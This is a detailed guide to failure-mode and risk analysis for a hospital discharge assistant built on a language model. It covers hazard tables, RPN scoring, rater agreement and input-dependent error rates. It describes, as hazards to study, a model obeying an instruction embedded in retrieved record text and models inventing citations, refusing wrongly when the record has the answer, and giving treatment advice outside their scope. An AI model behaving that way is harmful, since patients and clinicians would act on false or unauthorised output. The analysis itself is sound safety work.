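In the last step, the team traces each failure forward to work out what happens next, who could still stop it, when a person becomes exposed, and what injury could result. IMDRF advises considering possible harms before adding any risk controls. Otherwise, the team might drop a failure from the list because they expect a future safeguard to catch it.

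### Why "hallucination" is too coarse for a worksheet row

A team that enters "model hallucinates" as a failure mode will struggle to complete the rest of the FMEA row, because the term covers errors with different causes and effects. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues sort medical hallucinations into factual errors, outdated references, spurious correlations, fabricated sources or guidelines, and incomplete chains of reasoning. The CREOLA framework, from the company TORTUS, sorts them into fabrication, negation, contextual and causality errors. Giving the model a current document may fix an outdated reference that came from old training text, but it would not fix a wrong dosing frequency when the correct one was already in the prompt.

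These categories describe what is wrong with the text, but a worksheet row also has to show what somebody would do because of it. According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, a patient in England was told they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The test result had read "null demyelination", but an AI scribe, which drafts notes from a consultation, had dropped "null". An analyst could call this an omission, because a word is missing, or a hallucination, because the note now states something without support. Calling it "lost negation" avoids that choice and suggests a test, which is to give the product records with words like "no", "not" and "stopped" and check whether the output keeps their meaning.

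The term "hallucination" also leaves out two failures that the assistant's team needs to consider: wrongful refusals, which invent no clinical facts, and out-of-scope advice, which may be true.

Even "wrong frequency" is too broad to have a single severity. Patients on weekly methotrexate often also take folic acid, a vitamin, once a week. If the draft says "daily" for the folic acid, the patient probably won't be harmed, but the same error for methotrexate can kill. Severity also depends on the patient. The kidneys clear methotrexate from the body, so someone with poor kidney function is in danger sooner. Omitting a penicillin allergy might lead to a rash in one patient and a fatal reaction in another. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, say that the significance of a technical failure in an infusion pump likewise depends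 on the intended use and the patient.

A reasonable compromise is to split a failure mode into separate rows only where the severity changes, because a row for every combination of medicine and patient would make the worksheet unusable. The assistant's 4,000 drafts a year with a weekly medicine would need at least two rows, one for medicines that can kill if a patient takes them daily and one for the rest.

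### The assistant's hazard table

The table below has one example for each main type of failure. A full worksheet would be longer.

| Failure mode | Function and example | Hazardous situation | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong frequency | Generate: draft has "daily" for weekly methotrexate | Patient holds an instruction to take a weekly medicine daily | Methotrexate poisoning, possibly death |
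| Wrong dose or unit | Generate: draft has "5 ml" of morphine solution where the record has "5 mg" | Patient holds an instruction to take too much morphine | Drowsiness, slowed breathing, possibly death |
| Wrong route | Generate: draft tells the patient to put ear drops in the eye | Patient holds an instruction to use the drops in the wrong place | Eye irritation or injury |
| Lost negation | Generate: "do not restart ramipril" becomes "restart ramipril" | Patient holds an instruction to take a medicine that the doctor has stopped | Kidney injury or low blood pressure |
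| Wrong patient | Retrieve: software fetches the record of someone with the same name | Patient holds another person's instructions | Depends on the medicines; possibly death |
| Omitted allergy | Retrieve: software leaves out the allergy list, and the assistant answers "none recorded" | Staff treat a patient with a penicillin allergy as having none | Rash, or a severe allergic reaction |
| Outdated guidance | Generate: asked for the date of the next blood test, which is not in the record, the assistant gives an interval from old guidance | Patient takes a toxic medicine without timely tests | Organ damage that a test would have caught |
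| Invented citation | Generate: asked for the source of a changed dose, the assistant cites a clinic letter that does not exist | Reviewer accepts the wrong dose, and the patient holds it | Overdose or untreated illness |
| Wrongful refusal | Generate: assistant replies that the record has no time for the last anticoagulant dose, though it has one | Staff give a second dose too soon | Bleeding |
| Out-of-scope advice | Generate: assistant advises stopping an anticoagulant before a procedure | Patient goes without the anticoagulant though no prescriber has decided it | Stroke or another clot |

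Some rows interact, such as those for an invented citation and another error in the same output. The citation doesn't injure anyone by itself, but it makes a reviewer less likely to question the other error, which raises the review miss rate, m. The team should link the rows for the two errors so that neither looks harmless on its own.

IMDRF suggests that, for software, teams can treat a loss of effectiveness as a kind of harm, including when the software supplies no data. This helps keep wrongful refusals on the list, which teams could otherwise easily dismiss because the nurse can open the record. Under ISO's definition of harm, the team still has to trace each refusal to an injury or other damage, such as the bleeding in the row above.

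### The dose case in full

The FMEA row for this failure already lists two causes, a wrong token and an ambiguous record. The team can add a third, in which the record lists weekly methotrexate next to daily folic acid and the model assigns the daily frequency to methotrexate.

The nurse or pharmacist then reviews the leaflet and corrects the error if they notice it. Otherwise, the software files the leaflet and the patient takes it home. The hazardous situation begins when the patient receives the leaflet, before they take any extra tablets. The patient then follows the instruction and takes methotrexate every day. The drug damages the bone marrow, and the patient may die from an infection or bleeding.

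The same failure can produce a second hazardous situation. Suppose the patient's general practitioner receives a copy of the leaflet and enters "daily" in the next prescription. The label on the box will then repeat the error and no longer contradict the leaflet. Participants in the MHRA workshop noted that the risk increases when generated text reaches more people. The team therefore has to follow the assistant's filed copy as well as the printed one.

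A patient can also end up with the same leaflet if the reviewer corrects "daily" to "weekly" but the software files the uncorrected draft. This failure needs its own row under "file", because P1 = g × m covers only errors that the reviewer misses.

### The scope case in full

The nurse asks about the anticoagulant, which the record lists without any decision about stopping it for the procedure. A suitable answer would state that no decision is recorded and direct the nurse to the prescriber. The failure mode is an answer that recommends stopping the drug.

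One cause is that a general model has learned from a great deal of medical text, so treatment advice is a likely continuation of a treatment question. The manufacturer may have forbidden such advice in the prompt, but the team should not assume that the instruction works. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, found that two popular models readily produced device-like decision support despite instructions to comply with FDA guidance. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but the team should test this in the finished product.

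The wording of the question can be another cause. Onitiu and colleagues point out that a clinician's existing suspicion can shape both the prompt and the model's answer. A clinician who asks "Which day do we stop it?" assumes that the drug should be stopped, and the assistant may simply supply a day.

Nobody reviews the model's answer before the nurse sees it. If the answer wrongly advises stopping an anticoagulant before a procedure and the nurse withholds the next dose, the patient is in the hazardous situation and may have a stroke or another clot. The danger is greater for a patient with a mechanical heart valve than for many others on the same drug. Wrongly advising the nurse to continue the drug can also cause harm, because the patient may bleed during the procedure. The worksheet needs to include both errors.

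Even if the advice was right and the prescriber would also have stopped the drug, the record still has no order, so nobody has set a date for restarting it. A correct answer can therefore lead to the same clot a week later.

### How to classify out-of-scope advice

If the team classifies outputs only as correct or incorrect, it will count good advice about an anticoagulant as a success even when giving that advice is outside the product's intended purpose. Recording the event only as misuse shifts responsibility to the nurse, who may not have realized that the request went beyond that purpose. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that free-text instructions can take a product's output beyond its intended purpose even when the user does not intend this.

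The more useful test is whether the output performs a function outside the intended purpose. Zhou also treats advice beyond a feature's declared scope as a risk, even when it is technically correct. In the worksheet, the analyst can then record the nurse's question as foreseeable misuse in the sequence of events and the assistant's answer as the failure mode.

Unless the team validates the assistant's treatment advice and brings this function into the intended purpose, the severity in the row has to reflect the answers that would be wrong. A clinician might object that a correct answer at night may serve the patient better than a refusal, but the manufacturer's tests measure how accurately the assistant reproduces records, not how often its treatment advice is right. The nurse also cannot tell a good answer from a bad one by its style.

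Free text makes the problem larger because staff can ask anything. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA's discussion paper lists uncertainty about the limits of intended use as a risk of generative AI devices. The agency also doubts that evaluation methods for software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs will suit these devices.

Because nobody can list every question, the team can instead list kinds of decision: starting a drug, stopping it, changing its dose, crushing a tablet, treating a different group of patients, making a diagnosis. Each kind gets a row with several example questions. Some questions will still be borderline. For example, "Is the next dose before or after the procedure?" can be answered with just two times from the record, but the nurse may treat the answer as a reason to withhold the dose. The team should write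 down how it classifies such questions so that testers and reviewers later classify them the same way.

### How complete is the list?

No technique can prove that a hazard list is complete. The practical response is to combine sources that miss different things.

Hazard identification usually starts with expert brainstorming. Ward staff know how people write prescriptions and check drafts in practice, but the hazards identified depend on who takes part. Published studies offer limited help. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a scoping review, found that only six of the studies it covered (20%) analysed failures, and only one examined risks to patient safety.

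Incident reports contain failures that the team would not have thought of, such as the lost "null". That case comes from a warning by Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, which found that patients are often the ones who notice errors by AI scribes, according to The Next Web. A team should therefore read complaints from patients as well as reports from staff. Both miss errors that nobody noticed, and staff may not report the ones they do notice. MHRA workshop participants thought that many clinicians don't know that the Yellow Card scheme, the UK's system for reporting safety problems with medicines and devices, covers software.

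In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the product fail. Zhou notes that curious users and harmless queries can set off the same failures as attackers, and that a model may obey instructions embedded in text retrieved by the software. For instance, a doctor might write "do not discuss methotrexate with the family" in a patient's record, and the model could treat this as an instruction and leave methotrexate out of the patient's leaflet. One such result is enough to add a row to the hazard analysis, but it doesn't show how often the failure will happen on a ward.

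### Language models as assistants to the analyst

A team can also ask a language model to suggest hazards. In an early experiment reported in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about a simple water heater. Fifty answers (64%) contained something correct and useful, and 46 (59%) contained something incorrect. The answers got worse as the heater's design became more complicated. The model is long obsolete, but later work also found a mixture of useful and wrong suggestions.

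The most relevant study is *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026), which examined the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based tool that outlines organs and tumours on a CT scan and plans radiotherapy. Experts had already analysed the tool twice without language models, listing 68 failure modes in the first study and 290 in the second, which set a demanding baseline for any new findings.

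The team included medical physicists, software developers and quality assurance engineers, all with at least three years' experience with the tool. Each member chose one of four models (ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, phi4-reasoning-14B or OpenAI's oss-120B) and questioned it in their own way. Some supplied the user manual, and others asked about particular risks such as data handling. The team then pooled the suggestions, removed the unsuitable ones and scored the rest by consensus, without looking at the models' scores.

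The models produced 190 candidate failure modes. The team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that the earlier analyses had not included. Software errors accounted for 40 of these and operator errors for 19. The experts' ratings on ten-point scales gave the 79 an average RPN of only 36, and three exceeded the threshold of 125 from an earlier study. All three concerned people's roles. In the highest, with an RPN of 360, users skip their own quality checks because they assume the software has already done them. In the second (256), staff silently leave the responsibility to someone else, and in the third (192), nobody has the job of checking the outlines.

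Two groups of clinical users in South Africa found these risks plausible. They added that their centres had safeguards, such as a final review by the oncologist, and that they had not seen most of the failures in practice.

The models were much worse at scoring than at suggesting. A higher detectability score again means that a failure is harder to detect.

| Average over the 79 failure modes | Models | Experts |
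|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detectability | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| RPN | 110 | 36 |

The models' higher scores matter more because the models also ranked the failures in a different order from the experts. The concordance index, roughly the share of pairs of failures that both ranked the same way, was 0.53. Nair and colleagues call this modest agreement, but ranking at random would give about 0.5.

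The 79 new entries are good evidence that models can add to an expert list, but the study had no comparison group. The same specialists might have found some of these failures in another meeting without a model, and their prompts and filtering contributed to the result. What counts as new is also debatable, because an earlier analysis already included "necessary physics QA not performed", which is close to the top-ranked entry. Nair and colleagues count the two separately because they attribute the earlier one to too much trust in the automated plan and the new one to confusion over roles. The study design also cannot show how many hazards the models missed.

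Other studies suggest that the hazards models miss may be the important ones. Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety analysis, 29 of them about FMEA. In studies that relied mainly on prompting, models repeatedly missed rare hazards, produced generic or duplicate entries and left assumptions unstated. Few of the papers dealt with medical devices. Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend linking every suggestion to evidence about the actual device and having an expert accept or reject it on record. They also think models could be useful for finding gaps in an argument people have already written.

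The radiotherapy results suggest that the table above lacks at least one row for the discharge assistant. Both a nurse and a pharmacist can check a draft, so each may assume that the other has done it, and the leaflet goes out unread. The team would do well to write its own list of hazards before it uses a model to generate one, since a long, fluent list could discourage people from looking further. If the product uses the same model, the team should also watch for errors that the model both makes and fails to list. For example, a model that confuses two drug names in a leaflet may not list that confusion as a hazard.

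## How are language-model failures scored, and do the raters agree?

After listing the failures, the assistant's team has to score each one for severity, occurrence and detectability. The team has few published examples to follow for generated text. *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of clinical summarization. Half analysed failures, but only one explicitly analysed the risk to patients.

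### Three scoring exercises

In *Implementing Generative AI in Radiation Oncology*, Faught, Klages and colleagues used expert judgement to score the possible failures of a language model meant to advise medical physicists at an Ohio hospital on departmental policies and professional guidance. Six physicists each listed ways the model could fail, which gave 22 different failure modes. They then independently scored each failure mode for probability of occurrence, severity and lack of detectability, and the team multiplied the average scores to get RPNs. Fourteen of the 22 reached 125, the level at which TG-100, an American report on risk analysis in radiotherapy, suggests paying more attention. The conference abstract does not name the highest-scoring failures.

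In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted errors in finished text. The study introduced CREOLA, and all its authors worked for TORTUS. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultation notes each, mostly varying the prompt or the workflow around GPT-4. Two doctors compared every note with the transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

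| | Sentences checked | Sentences with the error | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of hallucinations) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

A hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission, but omissions still accounted for more than three times as many major errors.

Asgari and colleagues then placed the major errors in a risk matrix with five levels of likelihood and five classes of harm. They class the death of one patient as "major", and only harm to several patients can be "catastrophic". The class for a wrong methotrexate instruction therefore depends on whether the team rates a single leaflet or everything the assistant writes. Rating everything is safer if the same wording in the record could cause the same mistake for many patients.

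*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what the assistant's team needs. A panel of eight experts from several disciplines at the Geneva University Hospitals used published studies and brainstorming to define 14 failure modes for generated clinical summaries. They adapted FMECA's occurrence, severity and detectability scales to five points each. Reviewers then worked independently, in two rounds, to apply the framework to 36 discharge summaries that the open model GPT-OSS 120B had generated from the real records of four patients. They rated the framework's usability at 79.2 out of 100 on an adapted standard questionnaire.

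The three exercises use the same vocabulary for different quantities.

| | Faught and colleagues | Asgari and colleagues | Bednarczyk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 22 possible failures | 450 notes | 36 summaries from four patients |
| Occurrence | Judged probability of the failure | Frequency of the error in a set of notes, in five bands | Five-point ordinal scale |
| Detectability | Judged difficulty of noticing the failure | Not scored | Five-point ordinal scale |
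| How they combine the scores | RPN | Matrix of likelihood and harm | FMECA framework |

### What an occurrence score counts

An occurrence score, like a probability of harm, depends on whether the team counts errors per sentence, per note or by some other unit. The 84 major hallucinations in the CREOLA study equal 0.65% of the sentences in the notes, which would put them in the study's lowest likelihood band, "very low" (under 1%). They also come to almost 19 per 100 notes, which falls in the "medium" band (10–60%), two levels higher. The study's conversion table uses errors per 25 examples, so the per-note figure is closer to its method.

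Published rates are hard to compare for the same reason. *CARE* (2026), which presents a method for catching errors in medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1–2% to 42%. The low figure, from Asgari and colleagues, is a share of sentences, while the high one, from another study, is the share of summaries with at least one hallucinated statement. For the assistant, the natural unit is the draft, because a patient receives the whole leaflet and one wrong line can cause harm.

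The 1.47% is also an average over 18 experiments, so it isn't the rate of any one product. In one experiment, GPT-4 broke the consultation into separate facts and then wrote the note from them. This produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with one in the experiment with the fewest. The assistant's team would have to count errors in the version it intends to release.

CREOLA's bands are too coarse for fatal errors. If just under 1% of the assistant's 4,000 yearly drafts with a weekly medicine said "daily", almost 40 drafts a year would be wrong, and the likelihood would still be "very low" on CREOLA's scale. The top occurrence score on Elahi's scale starts at 0.1%, so nearly all the distinctions it makes that matter for the dose case fall inside CREOLA's lowest band. With 25 notes per experiment, a single error means a rate of 4%, so a team can only reach "very low" by finding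 no errors.

The Geneva sample has the same limitation. One error in 36 summaries is a rate of 2.8%, well inside Elahi's top level. If reviewers find no errors of a certain kind, the true rate could still fall in any of the five levels. An error that occurs in one of every 1,000 summaries has about a 96% chance of not appearing in 36 independent ones.

The 36 summaries are not independent either, since they describe only four patients. If none of the four takes a weekly medicine, the assistant's dose error cannot appear, however many summaries are written. If one patient's record is confusing, several summaries may repeat the same mistake. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found this kind of clustering in a test of 34 models on clinical questions. More than half made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions. The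 Geneva exercise was a reasonable way to try out a scoring form, but the team would need many more patients to fill in the occurrence column for a rare error.

### What a detectability score means

For the assistant's drafts, detectability corresponds to the review miss rate, m. Asgari and colleagues leave detectability out and judge each error as if nobody would correct it. Their likelihood therefore corresponds to the output error rate, g. A team that reads it as the probability of harm will overestimate the risk.

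Radiotherapy scales often attach percentages to the ranks. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), occurrence runs from under 0.01% to over 5%, and the chance that a failure goes undetected runs from under 0.01% to over 20%. Such a scale suits a machine with automatic checks. It may be of little use when a busy nurse has to check fluent leaflet drafts, because missing a quarter of the wrong drafts gets the same worst score as missing all of them.

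Reviewers in a scoring exercise also know they are looking for errors, so they may misjudge how easy an error is to notice on a ward. The team should treat detectability as a guess until it has measured m with real users.

### Do the raters agree?

Simple percentages make agreement on rare errors look better than it is. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 drafts and each flags five, three of which are the same. They agree on those three and on the 93 that neither flagged, so their agreement is 96%. But two people who each flagged 5% of drafts at random would agree on 90.5% of them, almost always because neither had flagged anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

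κ = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are called "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

Bednarczyk and colleagues report moderate-to-substantial agreement on which failure modes were present, and good agreement on severity and detectability. Their reported results do not include agreement on occurrence. Agreement improved between the two rounds, so a hospital that adopts the framework should expect to give its raters practice before relying on their scores. In the CREOLA study, the senior clinician settled disagreements between the two doctors, and the main text gives no agreement statistic. Readers can't tell how far the 1.47% depends on that clinician's view of what counts as a hallucination.

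Other studies suggest that a failure's score could depend a good deal on who rates it. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026), two radiologists assessed 105 summaries written for patients. Their agreement on hallucinations, measured by an F1 score on which 1 means identical answers, was only 0.46. GPT-5 scored 0.52 against each of them, so it agreed with the radiologists about as well as they agreed with each other. Because their own agreement was low, this shows little about whether GPT-5's judgements are right.

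Raters seem to agree more easily on a whole document than on its details. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital and reports an agreement of 0.866 (Gwet's AC2) on the overall score. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, experts answered separate questions about layout and content, and the median kappa was only 0.36. They agreed least on the medicines section, which was also a weak point of the summaries. An FMEA of the assistant needs this kind of detailed judgement, because a leaflet can make a good overall impression and still contain a wrong word that could kill a patient.

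Disagreement can also arise before scoring, when people list the possible failures. Of the 22 failure modes that Faught and colleagues collected, half were named by only one physicist. The only one that all six named was that the model would have trouble handling updates to policies or procedures.

Agreement also depends on the raters' professions. *Real-time gated proton therapy*, an FMEA of a radiotherapy technique, found that medical physicists agreed consistently on severity but less well on occurrence and detectability. Adding radiation therapists increased the variation, particularly for those two scores. A team should still include therapists, because differing scores may reflect different knowledge. For the assistant, a pharmacist may know how often records contain ambiguous frequencies, and a ward nurse may know how carefully people read drafts at the end of a shift. If their scores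 differ, the team should find out what each of them knows before averaging the scores.

Clear definitions help raters score failures, but they don't remove the need for judgement. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* reproduces a scale from ISMP Canada, a medication safety organization, in which a severity of 3 means that the failure may increase the level of care, for example by requiring a hospital stay. Two raters can check a case against that definition more easily than against the word "moderate". In *Using Failure Mode, Effect and Criticality Analysis to Improve Safety*, from a COVID vaccination campaign, the whole team used explicit criteria and discussed every failure, but the paper still describes the choice and scoring of failures as unavoidably subjective.

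### What is wrong with the RPN?

Even if all raters agreed, the RPN would have a mathematical problem because it multiplies three ordinal scores, which rank failures but don't show how far apart they are. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplication assumes that such ratios are meaningful. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a proton therapy report that uses RPNs, cautions that the scores are ordinal quantities that experts assign, not directly measured risks.

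Consider two failures on ten-point scales:

| | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal failure | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Moderate failure | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |

The moderate failure ranks first, although the other one can kill. This ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If the team labelled the ten severity levels 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100, the levels would stay in the same order, but the ranking of the failures would reverse, because the fatal one would score 100 × 2 × 2 = 400 and the moderate one 16 × 4 × 4 = 256.

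Equal increases in risk also change the score by unequal amounts. On Elahi's occurrence scale, moving from 2 to 3 and moving from 3 to 4 each represent roughly a tenfold increase in frequency, but the first step raises the RPN by 50% and the second by only 33%.

Very different failures can have the same RPN. Three five-point scales allow 125 combinations of scores but only 30 different products. A fatal failure that is very rare and hard to detect (5 × 1 × 4) gets 20, and so does a trivial failure that happens all the time and is equally hard to detect (1 × 5 × 4).

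Multiplying the scores also magnifies disagreement between raters. Suppose two raters both give the dose case a severity of 5 and a detectability of 3, but one rates occurrence at 2 and the other at 4. Their RPNs are 30, which falls in Elahi's middle band, and 60, which falls in the top band.

Faught and colleagues found an example of a severe failure with a low RPN. They gave a language model 32 professional reports, including TG-100, and had it carry out an FMEA of its own use as an adviser. Nine of the ten failure modes it listed had RPNs above the cutoff of 125. The other fell below the cutoff despite having the maximum severity of 10, which means its occurrence and detectability scores multiplied to 12 or less (for example, 3 × 4). A team that worked only on failures above the cutoff would have skipped it.

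### Alternatives to the RPN

The simplest remedy is a severity-first rule, under which the team reviews every failure that could kill or permanently injure someone, whatever its RPN, and uses the other scores only to decide the order of work. Elahi's rule for failures that can hurt someone is a weaker safeguard of this kind.

A severity-first rule would keep the dose case from falling below a cutoff. But it doesn't rank the failures within the top severity group, and a medicines product has many of those, so the team still needs some way to choose between them. In the assistant's hazard table, three of the ten rows list death as a possible harm, and a stroke or a severe allergic reaction can also be fatal.

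Car manufacturers have moved from the RPN to a lookup table, which the American and German industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, published in their joint FMEA handbook in 2019. The table assigns an "action priority" of high, medium or low to each combination of severity, occurrence and detection, giving most weight to severity and least to detection. The ranks are not multiplied, so they only have to be in the right order. The priority shows how urgently the team should consider further action and is not an estimate of risk.

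The table is an improvement, but it still gives the fatal failure in the example above, with scores of 10, 2 and 2, a low action priority, the same as the moderate failure. Under the table, a fatal failure is low priority if it is rare enough and the checks are good enough. This is reasonable for a car part with years of test data, but for a language model the occurrence and detection scores may be guesses.

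The boundaries in the table can also be abrupt. A failure with a severity score of 10, an occurrence score of 3 and a detection score of 4 has a low priority, but raising the occurrence score to 4 makes the priority high. Two raters could easily differ by one point on the assistant's occurrence score.

For the assistant, the team could sensibly apply the severity-first rule, keep the three scores in separate columns, and record the evidence for each. If raters disagree on a score, the team can work out the action priority once with each rater's score. The disagreement matters little unless the priority changes, in which case the team knows which score to investigate. Neither the action priority nor the RPN can replace the risk estimate, because both leave out P2.

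### Can software score severity?

Expert scoring is slow, and a manufacturer may want to check thousands of outputs after every change to the product. One approach is to search for wording that could be dangerous if a patient acted on it. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a risk-sensitive hallucination score based on six types of wording: treatment directives, contraindications, doses, urgency cues, high-alert medicines and overconfident claims. The software looks for set words and phrases, each with a weight that Doshi chose by hand, and calculates:

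score = (sum of the weights of the phrases found) / (1 + log(1 + length in tokens))

The division keeps answers from scoring high merely because they are long, but it also gives the same dangerous sentence a lower score in a longer answer. With natural logarithms, one instruction to stop an anticoagulant scores about 32% less in a 500-token answer than in a 50-token one, although the danger to a patient who follows it is the same. Because the score sums the weights, several mild phrases can also outscore a single fatal one.

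Despite its name, the score does not detect hallucinations, and Doshi states that it does not assess whether an answer is correct. This limitation is decisive in the dose case. "Take methotrexate once daily" and "take methotrexate once weekly" both contain a medicine, a directive and a frequency, so the fatal leaflet and the correct one get the same score unless someone has given "daily" a higher weight. That weight would also penalize every medicine that patients should take daily. A leaflet that leaves out a medicine could even score better, because the missing text contains nothing to match. Doshi also acknowledges that set phrases may miss subtle unsafe advice. For example, a pattern for "stop taking" would not match "you can leave out the blood thinner until after the procedure".

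The first experiment can't show how well the score works for doses, because the software found no dose expression in any of the models' answers. The experiment used 200 invented patient questions and three small, old FLAN-T5 models.

In a later paper, *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), Doshi replaced much of this method. Three language-model judges now rate the severity of each type of wording from 0 to 5, using written definitions. The overall score is the highest severity in the answer, which follows the severity-first principle. The earlier version added severities together, and this was its main arithmetic fault because severity is ordinal.

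The judges rated six models' answers to 200 real patient questions. Doshi measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Type of wording | Agreement on severity |
|---|---|
| Dose | 0.71 |
| Urgency | 0.66 |
| Contraindication | 0.62 |
| Treatment directive | 0.53 |
| Overconfident claim | 0.31 |
| High-alert medicine | 0.19 |

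The lowest figure, for high-alert medicines, is the most worrying for the assistant. The judges often disagreed about whether this category applied, even though they work from a published list of the medicines, which includes anticoagulants and methotrexate. They also have to decide whether the answer gives an instruction about the medicine or only mentions it. The judges are all language models, and Doshi had not yet finished comparing their ratings with those of clinicians, so even the 0.71 for doses shows only how consistent the judges are with each other, not whether their ratings are accurate.

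Doshi found almost no correlation between the severity scores and a measure of factual error (−0.065 across 300 answers) and concluded that the two are independent. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the error measure is the share of a doctor's essential points that a small language model fails to find in the answer. This mostly captures omissions, and errors in the measure would tend to hide any correlation. The advice to test for both is still sound. Under the new definitions, any dosing instruction for a high-alert medicine can receive a 5, so a correct methotrexate leaflet may get the same score as one with a fatal error.

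The method suits the scope case much better because any instruction to start or stop a drug is out of scope for the assistant, so software can detect the failure from the wording. Doshi's definitions use an instruction to stop an anticoagulant immediately as an example of severity 5. However, they cover advice to patients, and the assistant answers a nurse. The team would need to rewrite the definitions for staff and have clinicians check a sample of the results, including answers that the judges passed.

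Other automated scorers need similar checks. *CareGuardAI* (2026) uses a small language model to rate each answer on a five-level scale "adapted from ISO 14971". If the software can't interpret the model's rating, it can fall back on keywords, which have the same blind spots as Doshi's first method. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of AI in engineering, lists inconsistent scores for severity, occurrence and detection as a weakness of language models and calls for human validation.

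Faught and colleagues' comparison is a little more encouraging. Six of the language model's ten failure modes matched ones from the physicists, and in each match both RPNs fell on the same side of the 125 cutoff. But six matches are very few, and most failures in both lists were above the cutoff anyway. The matched RPNs also differed by as much as 144 points, which is more than the cutoff.

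## Why does a language model have no fixed failure rate?

An occurrence score assumes that a failure has a rate, an idea that comes from physical parts. If a manufacturer runs 1,000 pump motors for 1,000 hours each and five fail, the rate is five failures per million hours. Nobody can tell which motor will fail next, but the next 1,000 will fail at about the same rate if the factory builds them the same way and hospitals put them under the same load. The rate rises as the motors wear out, and longer tests can measure that increase.

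Failures in conventional software are systematic. The software doesn't wear out, but a design fault causes a failure every time the triggering conditions occur. For example, a prescribing program that cuts off every entry after 40 characters will always lose the word "weekly" from the end of a longer one. How often this happens on a ward depends on how many long entries the doctors type, which testing the program alone can't establish. This is one reason software teams often set the probability of failure to 1. But a programmer who finds the fault can see from the code which entries trigger it and remove it permanently.

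A language model's errors depend on both chance and the input. For each input x, the output has a probability p(x) of containing a specified error. The input is everything the model receives, including the prescription record and the manufacturer's instruction. The assistant might write "daily" in one run in a million when the record says "methotrexate 10 mg once weekly", but in one run in twenty when it says "MTX 10 mg Mon". Nobody can find the risky records by inspecting the model, because its billions of numerical weights contain no line of code for dosing frequency.

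The output error rate, g, is the average of p(x) over the inputs that the product meets in use:

g = Σ q(x) × p(x)

Here q(x) is the share of drafts that start from input x. The hospital's patients and staff determine q(x), while the model, its settings and the software around it determine p(x). A change in q(x) or p(x) can change g.

### Two models with the same error rate

Suppose model A errs 1% of the time on every prompt, while model B errs every time on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Both have a g of 1%, so either would make errors in about 40 of the 4,000 drafts with a weekly medicine that the assistant writes each year, but the two models behave very differently under test.

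| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 different prompts, one run each | About 100 errors | About 100 errors |
| One prompt chosen at random, 100 runs | 63% chance of at least one error | 99% chance of no errors, 1% chance of 100 |
| Three runs per prompt, keeping the majority answer | About 0.03% wrong | 1% wrong |

A team that runs each prompt once can't tell the models apart. Repeating a prompt exposes A's fault because its answers eventually differ. B gives the same answer to a prompt every time, so a tester who takes consistency as a sign of accuracy will trust its wrong answers as much as its right ones. The last row assumes that A's errors are independent from run to run.

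Real models fall between A and B. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* compared a GPT model and a Gemini model, each with its own prompting strategy, on 400 cases with five runs per case. At a temperature of 0.1, the GPT model changed its answer in 16.5% of cases and the Gemini model in 0.8%. Yet the two were about equally accurate when scored on their most common answer to each case (F1 scores of 0.744 and 0.730). So nearly all of the Gemini model's mistakes must be ones that repeating the run doesn't reveal.

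Dosing questions show a similar pattern. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, put 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen to eight models, five times each. The correct response to each question was "yes", "no" or a statement that the question lacked key information. GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent, giving the same answer in an average of 93.6% of its runs on a question, but its most common answer was right for only 54.8% of the questions. All eight models were more consistent than accurate, by 25 to 40 percentage points.

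### When the mix of inputs changes

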